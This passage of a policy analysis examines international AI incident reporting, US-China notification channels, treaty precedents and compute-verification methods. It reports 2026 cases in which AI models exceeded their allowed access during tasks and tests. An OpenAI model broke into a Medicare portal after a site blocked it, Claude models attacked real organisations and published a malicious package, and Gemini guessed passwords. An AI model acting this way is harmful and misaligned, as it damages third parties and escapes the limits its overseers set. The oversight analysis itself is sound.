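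This subject is narrower than the OECD's, which helps because a developer can see a containment failure whether or not it causes harm. The rule would therefore cover the July attack without any argument over damages, but it would leave out fake images, fraud and most harm from chatbots. The proposal lacks a deadline, a rule on how serious a failure must be to require a report, and a penalty for not reporting. Eventual publication would also give non-members access, which goes further than the test-ban system's sharing among member states.

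David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told the Canadian technology site BetaKit that its drafters had consulted people in both AI and security. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) also reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had floated an international "technology stability board" whose tasks would include incident reporting.

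Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. According to the broadcaster CNA, he sees the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as signs of an existential risk. His view is a reason to doubt the letter's more alarming warnings, but a weak reason to oppose a registry. Aviation authorities, for example, investigate near misses without assigning blame so that engineers can learn from them.

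The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission demand reports from the largest developers, but it does not give other governments a right to those reports, and its definition of a serious incident mostly requires harm to have occurred. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters a few days before the letter appeared that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Given the Commission's powers, her claim is reasonable for incidents within the EU's reach.

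### A channel between two governments

The United States and China chose a smaller arrangement. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), and the two sides planned another round of talks by November (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

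US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the channel would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. But on 16 November, VOA (2026) cited a Reuters report that the channel was not yet operational and that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

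Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) had said they were expected to discuss the channel's details. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* describes a Chinese statement promising more cooperation on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), published two days after the meeting, reports an understanding on military decisions but gives no start date for the channel.

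The channel's main purpose is to stop an incident or a misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis. In the July attack, the public did not know whose agent had broken in until five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have suspected an American intelligence agency. A notice from Washington could have helped, but only after OpenAI itself found out on 20 July, so the channel's speed is limited by how quickly companies recognise their own agents.

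Both governments would also need a way to get the information. Lee and Hedlin explain that a new US task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is developing ways for the government to receive reports but is not a regulator. In China, several agencies share responsibility for AI. Some lack technical expertise, and many of the best experts work at private institutes with no power to inspect companies' internal logs. Even a working channel would serve only two countries, so other governments would still depend on public disclosures.

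### The nuclear precedent

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a fuller model. A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded on 26 April that year, but the Soviet Union announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention five months later.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state where the accident happens must notify the countries at risk and the IAEA "forthwith", and the IAEA then informs the convention's other members. The notice should include the time, place, probable cause and expected course of the accident, and the state must send updates as the situation develops. Each member also names a contact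 point, and the IAEA keeps its own available around the clock.

An AI version could copy nearly all of this, which would answer most of the questions the US-China announcement left open. The border condition would need to change. Applied literally, it might treat the July attack as a domestic matter because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, even though people around the world use Hugging Face. Bessent's description of the channel avoids this problem by covering serious incidents with a country's own models wherever the effects appear.

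The convention has weaknesses that an AI agreement modelled on it would share. It sets no radiation level above which a government must report, so the state responsible for the accident decides whether the release is significant. It also makes reporting nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, and governments would probably want a similar exemption for military AI.

The larger difference is that other countries may be unable to detect an AI incident themselves. After Chernobyl, any downwind country with a radiation monitor could tell that something had happened, which made it hard for the Soviet Union to stay silent. An AI agent's escape may show up only in company logs. If the agent attacks nobody, or its victim does not notice, other governments may have no evidence to use in challenging a state that does not report the escape.

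## Relying on AI companies to report on themselves

A monitoring pool would get much of its data from the companies it covers. A company can fail to notice what its own systems did, or it can know and say nothing, and both happened in 2026.

### Three late disclosures

In June 2026, OpenAI was training an experimental model on research questions, including one about Australian government spending on skin medicines. When one health agency's site blocked it, the model broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands on the portal, copied internal files and wrote files of its own, but did not open individual patients' records.

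Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude models had to find a piece of hidden information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. In fact they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that supplied the test environments, and the models attacked three real organisations. One model copied login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers ran.

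Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini was also taking a test that Irregular ran. The fictional target had the same name as a real company. Gemini guessed passwords to enter one company's system and used credentials from a public repository to enter two others.

| Case | Event | Company found out | Affected parties heard | Public heard | How it became public |
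|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | The Australian prime minister announced it |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic published a report |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | Late July | Date not published | 18 September | Google confirmed it after the Wall Street Journal asked |

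OpenAI notified Australia of a Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. The company therefore seems to have been unaware of it for up to 55 days, and then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia.

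The notice went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it for nine days. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had treated the incident as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*.

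The notice to Services Australia, which runs the portal, was also inaccurate. It stated that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but OpenAI's public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A pool that stored only the first notice would have understated the breach.

Anthropic was much quicker once it started looking. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, and found all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its records since as early as April.

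Google did not publicly disclose the intrusions for about seven weeks after Irregular alerted it. It argued that they did not warrant disclosure because they caused no harm, and compared them to a "bug bounty", in which a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its systems (News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026)). The comparison is weak because companies that offer bounties invite people to test them, and nothing suggests that these three had invited Gemini. Google said it had notified the three companies and the federal authorities, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. If so, the US government had a report it could have shared through an international pool, while other governments knew nothing.

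### What a company gains by keeping quiet

An admission can help victims sue, worry investors, give rivals a selling point and attract regulators. In Australia, the breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Google's investors seemed less concerned. Its parent company's shares were up 0.25 percent in after-hours trading on the day Google confirmed the intrusions, but one evening's trading in a company that size is poor evidence of how investors would treat a smaller developer.

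Rivalry can also encourage disclosure. In its report, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its account, then listed four differences between the two companies' incidents, most of which favored Anthropic. A company that admits a failure after a rival has done so attracts less negative publicity and can present itself as the more careful of the two.

In a simple model, a company loses *D* if it discloses an incident now and *E* if it stays silent and somebody else exposes the incident later, which happens with probability *p*. A company that cares only about these losses will disclose if *D* is less than *p* × *E*. If the loss from exposure would be five times the loss from disclosure, the company will stay silent whenever *p* is below 20 percent.

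Companies also have other motives. Anthropic published within a week of finding the intrusions, even though the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them, so the risk of exposure was probably low. The model is still useful for comparing remedies, since a government can make exposure more likely, make it more damaging to the company, or make disclosure less damaging. None of these directly influences a company that does not know what its systems did.

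### Why the cases give no rate of non-reporting

Researchers cannot use the table to calculate how often companies fail to report incidents, because it includes only cases that have come to light. They would need to know the total number of incidents, including those that nobody has revealed.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular says the breaches Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed from its tests were all part of the same issue. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic then told Irregular, which says it notified the developers in late July. Without that first disclosure, the others might have stayed hidden for longer. After the first two companies came forward, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying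 AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

Anthropic found intrusions in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This rate covers only one company's hacking tests, as counted by that company, and it cannot show how often companies conceal intrusions.

A pool could eventually estimate the number of hidden incidents with a method ecologists use to count animals. It needs two lists compiled independently, such as one from developers and one from victims. Suppose developers report 40 incidents, victims report 30, and 10 appear on both lists. Developers have reported a third of the incidents that victims reported. If they report the same share of all incidents, the total is 120, and 60 of them are on neither list.

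The estimate would be too low if the incidents that victims notice are also the ones that companies are most likely to report. It also requires some incidents to appear on both lists. Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had all failed to detect the intrusions, so none of them would have been on a victims' list. Hugging Face would have been, because it detected the attack before it knew who was responsible.

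### Scores for openness and for keeping promises

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to new indicators and the addition of companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

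The companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute, and how people used the models after release. A declaration of a training run would mainly report training compute, so contributing to a pool would mean disclosing a number that many developers choose not to publish.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public information to score 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders had no evidence that the company had kept its promise, though it could have guarded its weights well and published nothing about it.

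Neither study checked whether the published statements were true. Both are better evidence of how much companies disclose voluntarily than of how honestly they would answer mandatory questions.

### Ways to make reports more reliable

Legal duties to report allow governments to penalize companies that stay silent. California's SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a company the size of Google. In the Medicare case, a deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident could have shortened only the last 29 of the 84 days. A duty to search logs regularly would address the other 55 days, and Anthropic's one-day search suggests this is feasible. The law would have to specify what companies look for, though, since a company could choose a search that finds little.

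External auditors could check that a company had searched properly. Lee and Hedlin, in Delo, want an industry association or a government agency to choose and pay the auditors, so that the auditors do not depend on the companies they examine. They also want auditors to have a duty to report. Governments have limited capacity to do this work themselves. By Lee and Hedlin's figures, the main American agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, and American developers released 59 notable models in 2025. The British agency has almost $90 million a year, and British developers released one notable model in 2025.

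Irregular's role shows why an outside firm is not automatically an independent check. Its test environments contributed to the problem. It knew about incidents at several competing companies by late July and informed the developers, but the public had to wait for each company to speak. If testing firms had been required to report directly to a pool, members could have learned of the Google incidents weeks before the newspaper did. But developers might respond to such a requirement by moving the riskiest tests in-house, where no outside firm would see the results.

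Evaluators could also work inside a company, with continuous access to its logs and staff. Earlier arms control agreements set a precedent by stationing permanent inspectors at missile factories. Wasil and colleagues note that the New START treaty between the United States and Russia replaced them with periodic visits and data exchanges, possibly because of the cost and because the two sides trusted each other more by then. Russia halted the visits in August 2022. A company could likewise withdraw an evaluator's access unless the law guaranteed it.

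An evaluator would also need permission to share its findings with someone outside the company. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, which would give METR every transcript and some access to the models. The review could test Anthropic's account of the incidents it found. Finding incidents Anthropic missed would require searching the other 141,000 runs, and even a resident team could read only a sample of a large developer's logs.

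Whistleblowers can reveal what a company conceals. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, and an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear sites in 2002. AI staff have shown some willingness to speak publicly. More than 1,100 signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to support a way of deliberately pacing AI development, according to NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests*, though signing with so many others is much safer than leaking a secret alone.

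SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, mainly those whose job is to manage the most serious risks. It covers reports to American authorities and within the company, so it would not protect an employee who reported to an international pool. Whistleblowers also cannot report what nobody at the company has noticed, so none could have reported the Medicare case in its first 55 days.

Victims can report an incident even if the developer hides it, but only if they notice it. The Australian government's investigation is also examining why its own systems failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). Victims may also see the damage without knowing its cause. PyPI, the public library of Python software that hosted Claude's malicious package, removed it automatically after about an hour, but Anthropic still had to tell the PyPI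 team in July that one of its models was responsible.

Cloud and network providers could help to fill this gap. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets, and a provider might notice that much outgoing traffic from one customer. But criminals and security companies scan the internet constantly, and the provider could not easily tell an escaped model from them. A developer that owns its data centres may have no separate provider to notice the traffic.

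A pool could check a company's list of incidents against reports from testing firms, victims and software libraries, just as it could check compute declarations against power use. A mismatch would give a government a specific question to ask, though a match would not prove the list complete.

### Treaties that begin with declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with a problem much like AI's, because ordinary industry uses many of the chemicals it controls. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. A site that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year has to declare this to its government, which passes the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Sites that make more than 200 tonnes are also open to routine inspections, where OPCW staff check the declaration against what they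 find.

Inspectors use the declarations to decide where to go, and a separate procedure covers undeclared sites. Any member can request a challenge inspection of another at short notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only with a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. The test-ban treaty instead requires 30 votes in favour, so an inspection is much easier to start under the chemical weapons rules. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and other members eventually suspended some of its rights.

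The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Wasil and colleagues blame its failure to detect the Soviet programme partly on excessive reliance on self-reporting. The United States rejected one proposal for verifying the convention because it feared exposing companies' proprietary information, and AI developers would raise the same objection.

The test-ban network needs no declarations because its own recordings are the main evidence. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) proposes copying this approach for solar geoengineering, a proposed way of cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. States would measure the particle layer directly and put the results in a public database. Manufacturers would add trace elements to each batch so that an air sample would show whose particles it contained.

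They argue that states can accept limits without trusting each other if each can measure whether the others comply, so agreements based on independent observation are "more possible and more durable" than those based on self-reporting. As a warning, they describe the UN's register of objects launched into space, which relies on governments' own entries. States register objects late, describe their purpose vaguely and reveal little about military satellites. Ships' tracking transponders have a similar weakness, since crews evading sanctions can switch them off.

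Yahav and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the argument and acknowledge that they did not survey all international agreements. Yahav, Spector and Kushnir work at Stardust Labs, which has an interest in the engineered particles that the proposal requires. Some of the examples are better evidence that observation makes agreements possible than that it makes them last. The Open Skies Treaty allowed members to fly over one another's territory, and its observation system worked, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia left in 2021. The test-ban treaty has the strongest independent monitoring of all but has still not entered into force.

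Some treaties that begin with self-reporting have also succeeded. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, governments report how much of each controlled chemical their industries produce and consume. The IAEA has a good record of monitoring the nuclear material that countries declare.

Under the Montreal Protocol, however, officials check the reports against trade statistics, and scientists measure the chemicals in the atmosphere. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that emissions had risen even though governments were reporting almost no production of the chemical. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. The protocol also encourages honest participation by helping poorer countries pay for compliance and restricting trade with non-members. An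 AI pool would have to create its own incentives.

Of the data proposed for an AI pool, declarations of chips and large data centres could be checked most like nuclear test data, since sales records, satellite images and electricity meters provide some outside evidence. AI incidents have no equivalent of the air samples that anyone can take to look for signs of a nuclear test. Other governments would therefore have better grounds for trusting a company's count of its chips than its statement that none of its models had escaped that year.

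## Keeping pooled data confidential and secure

Power records and company logs are the best evidence for checking what AI companies report, but they are also what companies and governments most want to keep from their rivals. The test-ban network largely avoids this problem. Its seismic stations record earthquakes, quarry blasts and, very rarely, a nuclear test, and a rival could learn almost nothing from these recordings about how a factory works or where an army is weak. Other countries could also record many of the same waves with instruments on their own soil. The CTBTO can therefore send every recording to every member with little harm to anyone.

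States share less monitoring data when it could reveal military secrets. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, and within days several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data to the test-ban network's data centre in Vienna. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary.

Inspections were harder to agree on than recordings. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have reassured both sides, but they would also have given each side a chance to spy. The treaty that governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

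### What a pool could give away

An AI pool would hold several kinds of sensitive information:

- **Locations and capacity.** Satellite analysts have already catalogued many of the largest data centres. A register would add the smaller sites, the exact number of chips and the amount of spare capacity. A rival could work out how quickly a country could gather computing power in a crisis, and which sites to attack first.
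- **Timing of training runs.** Start and end dates would help competitors to predict when a company will release its next model.
- **Customers.** A cloud company's records show who rents its chips, and could reveal which data centres work for the armed forces or intelligence agencies.
- **Methods.** The training transcripts in Shavit's scheme contain the data and settings that a developer used. Baker and colleagues also count model weights and users' data among the industry's most sensitive information.
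- **Unpatched weaknesses.** A full report on how an AI agent broke into a system is also a guide to doing it again, until somebody fixes the flaw.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the confidentiality problem is most acute when basic facts, such as a site's location or computing capacity, inadvertently reveal something more sensitive. A government might be willing to publish a site's chip count but object strongly if the count showed that the site was too large for its declared purpose.

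### Why reassurance is risky

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the same problem explains why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to know whether it is. For a deal to work, monitoring must be likely enough to reveal cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain by breaking the deal and attacking.

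Suppose a secret weapons programme has a 5 percent chance of succeeding in a given period, and success is impossible to hide. If it doesn't succeed, spies have a 10 percent chance of discovering it. The total chance of exposure is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5 percent. If inspectors raise the chance of discovery from 10 to 60 percent, the total rises to 62 percent. But the inspectors may also learn where the air defences are. If no level of access is enough to detect cheating while keeping military secrets safe, no deal is possible, even when both states would be better off with one.

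Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was not hiding weapons, in their account, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. Most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

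An AI pool would be harder than the case in the model, in two respects. The model assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm, but the methods for detecting training runs do. It also has only one state receiving the information, whereas a pool with equal access would send it to every member, so a government deciding what to contribute would have to consider its most hostile recipient.

The trade-off is milder for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology, and therefore how much else an inspector might see. They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies:

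| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 | States limit inspections or rely on intelligence: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | States accept close inspection: nuclear technology | "Dead zone", where agreements almost always fail: cyber weapons, modern drones, anti-satellite weapons |

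Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors have to look closely to tell the two uses apart. But the technology has few other uses, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about the rest of the country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb.

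Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect controls on military AI to fail, because the difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in its code, and because so many industries will use AI that any access could expose unrelated secrets. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, even though violations would then be discovered only after the damage. This is a reason for states to share incident reports before they share chip data.

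Their argument only partly applies to a limit on training compute. The limit would cover a hospital's model and an army's model alike, so monitors would not have to tell them apart. They would still have to tell training from inference, and the same chips might be serving banks, laboratories and ministries. Daley therefore considers large AI clusters harder to monitor than missile silos, which satellites can count, but easier than biotechnology, where a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a weapon.

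### Daley's feedback loop

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, uses an imagined agreement between the United States and China to test the problem. Each country would declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on chips covered by the agreement. Undeclared or unmonitored runs above that level would be illegal. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering.

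A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive narrowly defined records of chip use. It would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access to a site if it found signs of a violation. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

The agreement would give each side warning of what the other is building, so that neither has to prepare for the worst. It would not cap AI development. Daley accepts that this assumes both sides want such warning. If a country expected a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, it would gain more by hiding its progress. The two-country case also leaves out other states that host chips or cloud services, whose help a real agreement would need.

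Daley's main requirement is "filterability", meaning that technical means and institutional rules should make it possible to separate the answer about compliance from everything else in the data. The inspected country should also be able to check what the secretariat collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they don't need would not be enough. Daley says it remains conjecture whether anyone could achieve filterability for large AI clusters against a determined state.

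Better analysis makes the requirement harder to meet. A program that can find a forbidden training run in a set of power readings may also be able to find a company's research schedule there. The loop then runs as follows:

1. A government fears what others could infer from its data, so it shares less.
2. With less data, the other side is less sure that the government is complying.
3. Better analysis recovers some of the lost certainty, but also makes it harder to know what else the remaining data reveal.
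4. The government assumes the worst and restricts its data further, while the other side asks for more access.
5. Opponents of the agreement in each country point to the remaining doubt and demand stricter proof, which requires still more access.

A technically better monitor can make agreement less likely. Governments also have to consider what future software could infer from data that others have stored.

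The individual steps have good historical support, including the 1963 dispute over inspections, but the whole loop has not been observed because no AI agreement has yet existed. Better analysis could also have the opposite effect if it let monitors ask for less. For example, the detector Kimpson and colleagues tested uses only power readings. A government might prefer sharing those readings to admitting inspectors, though they would still reveal a good deal.

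### What a month of power readings reveals

The site in the earlier example has 100,000 H100-class chips, and its computing equipment draws 140 MW at full load. Suppose its owner sends the pool one average figure a day for 30 days.

| Days | Average power |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | 85 MW |
| 7–16 | 138 MW |
| 17 | 30 MW |
| 18–27 | 138 MW |
| 28–30 | 85 MW |

From these numbers, a rival that knows the type of chip could infer quite a lot:

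- The site has close to 100,000 chips, because it reached 138 MW.
- Ordinary work takes only 85 MW, so the owner can free roughly 38,000 chips at short notice.
- A single large job probably ran from day 7 to day 27. If it was a training run at 40 percent of the chips' top speed, its 20 full days produced about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP.
- Something failed on day 17, and the engineers fixed it within about a day.

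With a year of readings, the rival could see how often the company runs large jobs. If the company's last three models each came out ten weeks after such a job ended, the rival could estimate the date of the next release. Daley warns that power data become even more revealing when combined with satellite images, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements.

Yet the same readings are poor evidence of compliance. Daily averages cannot show the rapid pulse that distinguishes training from inference, so the large job might have been three weeks of batch inference.

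Now suppose that equipment at the site analyses much finer readings and sends the pool only a yes-or-no answer on whether the site carried out an undeclared training run above 10^26 FLOP this month. The answer is "no", and the rival learns nothing about the failure on day 17, the spare chips or the dates.

Other governments would also be unable to check the answer. If the chips ran at 60 percent of top speed instead of 40, the same 20 days would produce about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the limit. With the daily readings, a government could notice how close the case was and ask about the chips' efficiency, which it would have no reason to do if it received only "no".

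Short answers also leak information if members can ask unlimited questions. Eight yes-or-no questions, each halving the possible range, are enough to find a day's power to within 1 MW, so a government could reconstruct the whole month with 240. To prevent this, the questions would need to be fixed in advance. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026), a theoretical paper, also notes that a checker's decision to accept or reject can itself reveal something about the private data.

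### Rules at three existing organisations

The three organisations that provide models for an AI agency have settled the question differently.

| | Who receives the data | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| CTBTO | Every member can have all the monitoring data | Members must protect whatever they receive in confidence |
| IAEA | Staff who need it for their work, and the governing board where necessary | The agency may not pass on what it learns to other states, with narrow exceptions |
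| OPCW | Every member receives the others' declarations; access to inspection details is narrower | Levels of classification, secrecy agreements for staff, and a commission for disputes |

The test-ban treaty requires the CTBTO to request only the information it needs and to protect what it learns about civil and military sites. In practice these rules matter mostly for inspections, because the monitoring network's recordings go to everyone.

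Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, dating from the early 1970s, a country can ask the agency to examine especially sensitive plant designs on the country's own premises, so the documents never go to Vienna. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests a similar approach to chip inventories, in which data centre operators would privately file detailed lists of chips, memory and networking equipment with a central authority. She rates the idea's feasibility as low for now, because no authority exists that could demand the lists. Companies might accept this arrangement more readily than open sharing, but other governments would have to rely on the authority's conclusions, because it would keep the lists private instead of adding them to a common pool.

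The chemical weapons rules are a compromise between protecting trade secrets and sharing information among members. Vaynman and Volpe write that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. The convention's confidentiality annex requires OPCW staff to sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Members still receive one another's declarations, which they can compare with their own intelligence.

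OPCW inspections also provide a working example of Daley's filterability. When inspectors analyse a sample at a factory, they can set the software to report only chemicals relevant to the convention, so that they do not see what else the sample contains. This works because chemists have a library of known substances to match against. For AI, an agreed limit on FLOP could serve the same purpose, but there is no comparable library of dangerous capabilities.

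### Sending results instead of data

According to an optimistic article in Lawfare (April 2026), an American site on law and national security, one country could run an agreed program on its private data and show the result to another. The second country could be certain that the right program had processed the right data. The United States and China could then check each other's compliance without giving up their secrets. Engineers have several ways of attempting this, but each protects secrets by withholding information another government might have used to reach its own conclusion.

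**Processing on site.** *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes adding equipment to existing data centres, including network taps that would record evidence of what the chips were doing. The owner would keep the evidence, and the verifier would receive only signed hashes, the short fingerprints that Shavit's scheme also uses.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing all the information that enters or leaves a data centre. The verifier could later pick some of the hashes at random and require the owner to produce the matching records. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the same design, the records would go into a secure environment that both sides rely on, which would release only an answer in an agreed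 format.

Under this design, a government that receives the answers has much less to study than a National Data Centre does. A seismologist can re-examine an old recording with a new theory in mind, whereas an analyst who holds hashes can ask only the questions that the agreement allows, and only while the owner still has the records.

The 30 power readings in the example average 118.5 MW. This average hides the large job and the failure, but it would also hide a forbidden run, because the site would just seem busy. National totals hide more, but only in countries with many data centres. If a country has only one large site, its total is that site's figure.

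Incident reports can be delayed in part. A pool could announce an incident at once and hold back the technical details until the affected companies had fixed the flaw. Software security researchers commonly give companies time to make such fixes. For training runs, delay defeats the purpose. The example cluster completes 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so a report three months after a run started would arrive about two months after it ended. Daley objects that an agreement that detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

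**Secure hardware.** Confidential computing, a protected mode on recent chips, lets a model's owner and an outside tester run an agreed program on private inputs from both, with each side seeing only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks this protection would probably not withstand every state. It suggests two alternatives that rely less on the chip's own security: a power meter that detects tampering and signs its readings, and a neutral data centre that rival countries build and guard together. The meter cannot reveal what a chip is computing, which protects the company but limits what the readings prove.

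Signed statements from hardware, known as attestation, can also create false confidence. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that attestation shows which code ran, but not whether the code enforced the right disclosure policy. If the approved program released too much, the hardware would still certify that it had run. The paper also cites demonstrations in which users sharing a multi-chip machine obtained information about one another through side effects of the hardware.

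A zero-knowledge proof demonstrates mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this idea to trained language models. The developer commits cryptographically to a fixed set of weights and proves that the model with those weights achieves a certain result on a public test. An auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the computation, and the developer has a negligible chance of passing off a different model or a false result.

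The main appeal for a monitoring pool is that every member could check the same proof. That would preserve some of the equality of the test-ban system, because a small country would not have to trust the secretariat or own a large computer. But a proof about one model does not cover models the developer did not mention. It also cannot establish facts outside the computation, such as whether a list of chips is complete. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) discusses related cases, such as a claim about a new drug that only a laboratory test can settle, and notes that other researchers have found limits on how efficiently anyone can check computations that depend on outside information.

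Computing time is a further obstacle. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, report that existing systems need hundreds of seconds to prove a single answer from a model with billions of parameters. At 300 seconds each, proofs for a million answers a day would require about 3,500 proving systems running around the clock. They propose checking samples instead, which takes less computation but gives a statistical assurance rather than a full proof.

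Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector who watches a country dismantle a nuclear warhead must be confident that the warhead is real without learning its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes this as a long-standing challenge, and more than 25 states belong to a partnership developing tools for such checks. AI researchers have begun similar work. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

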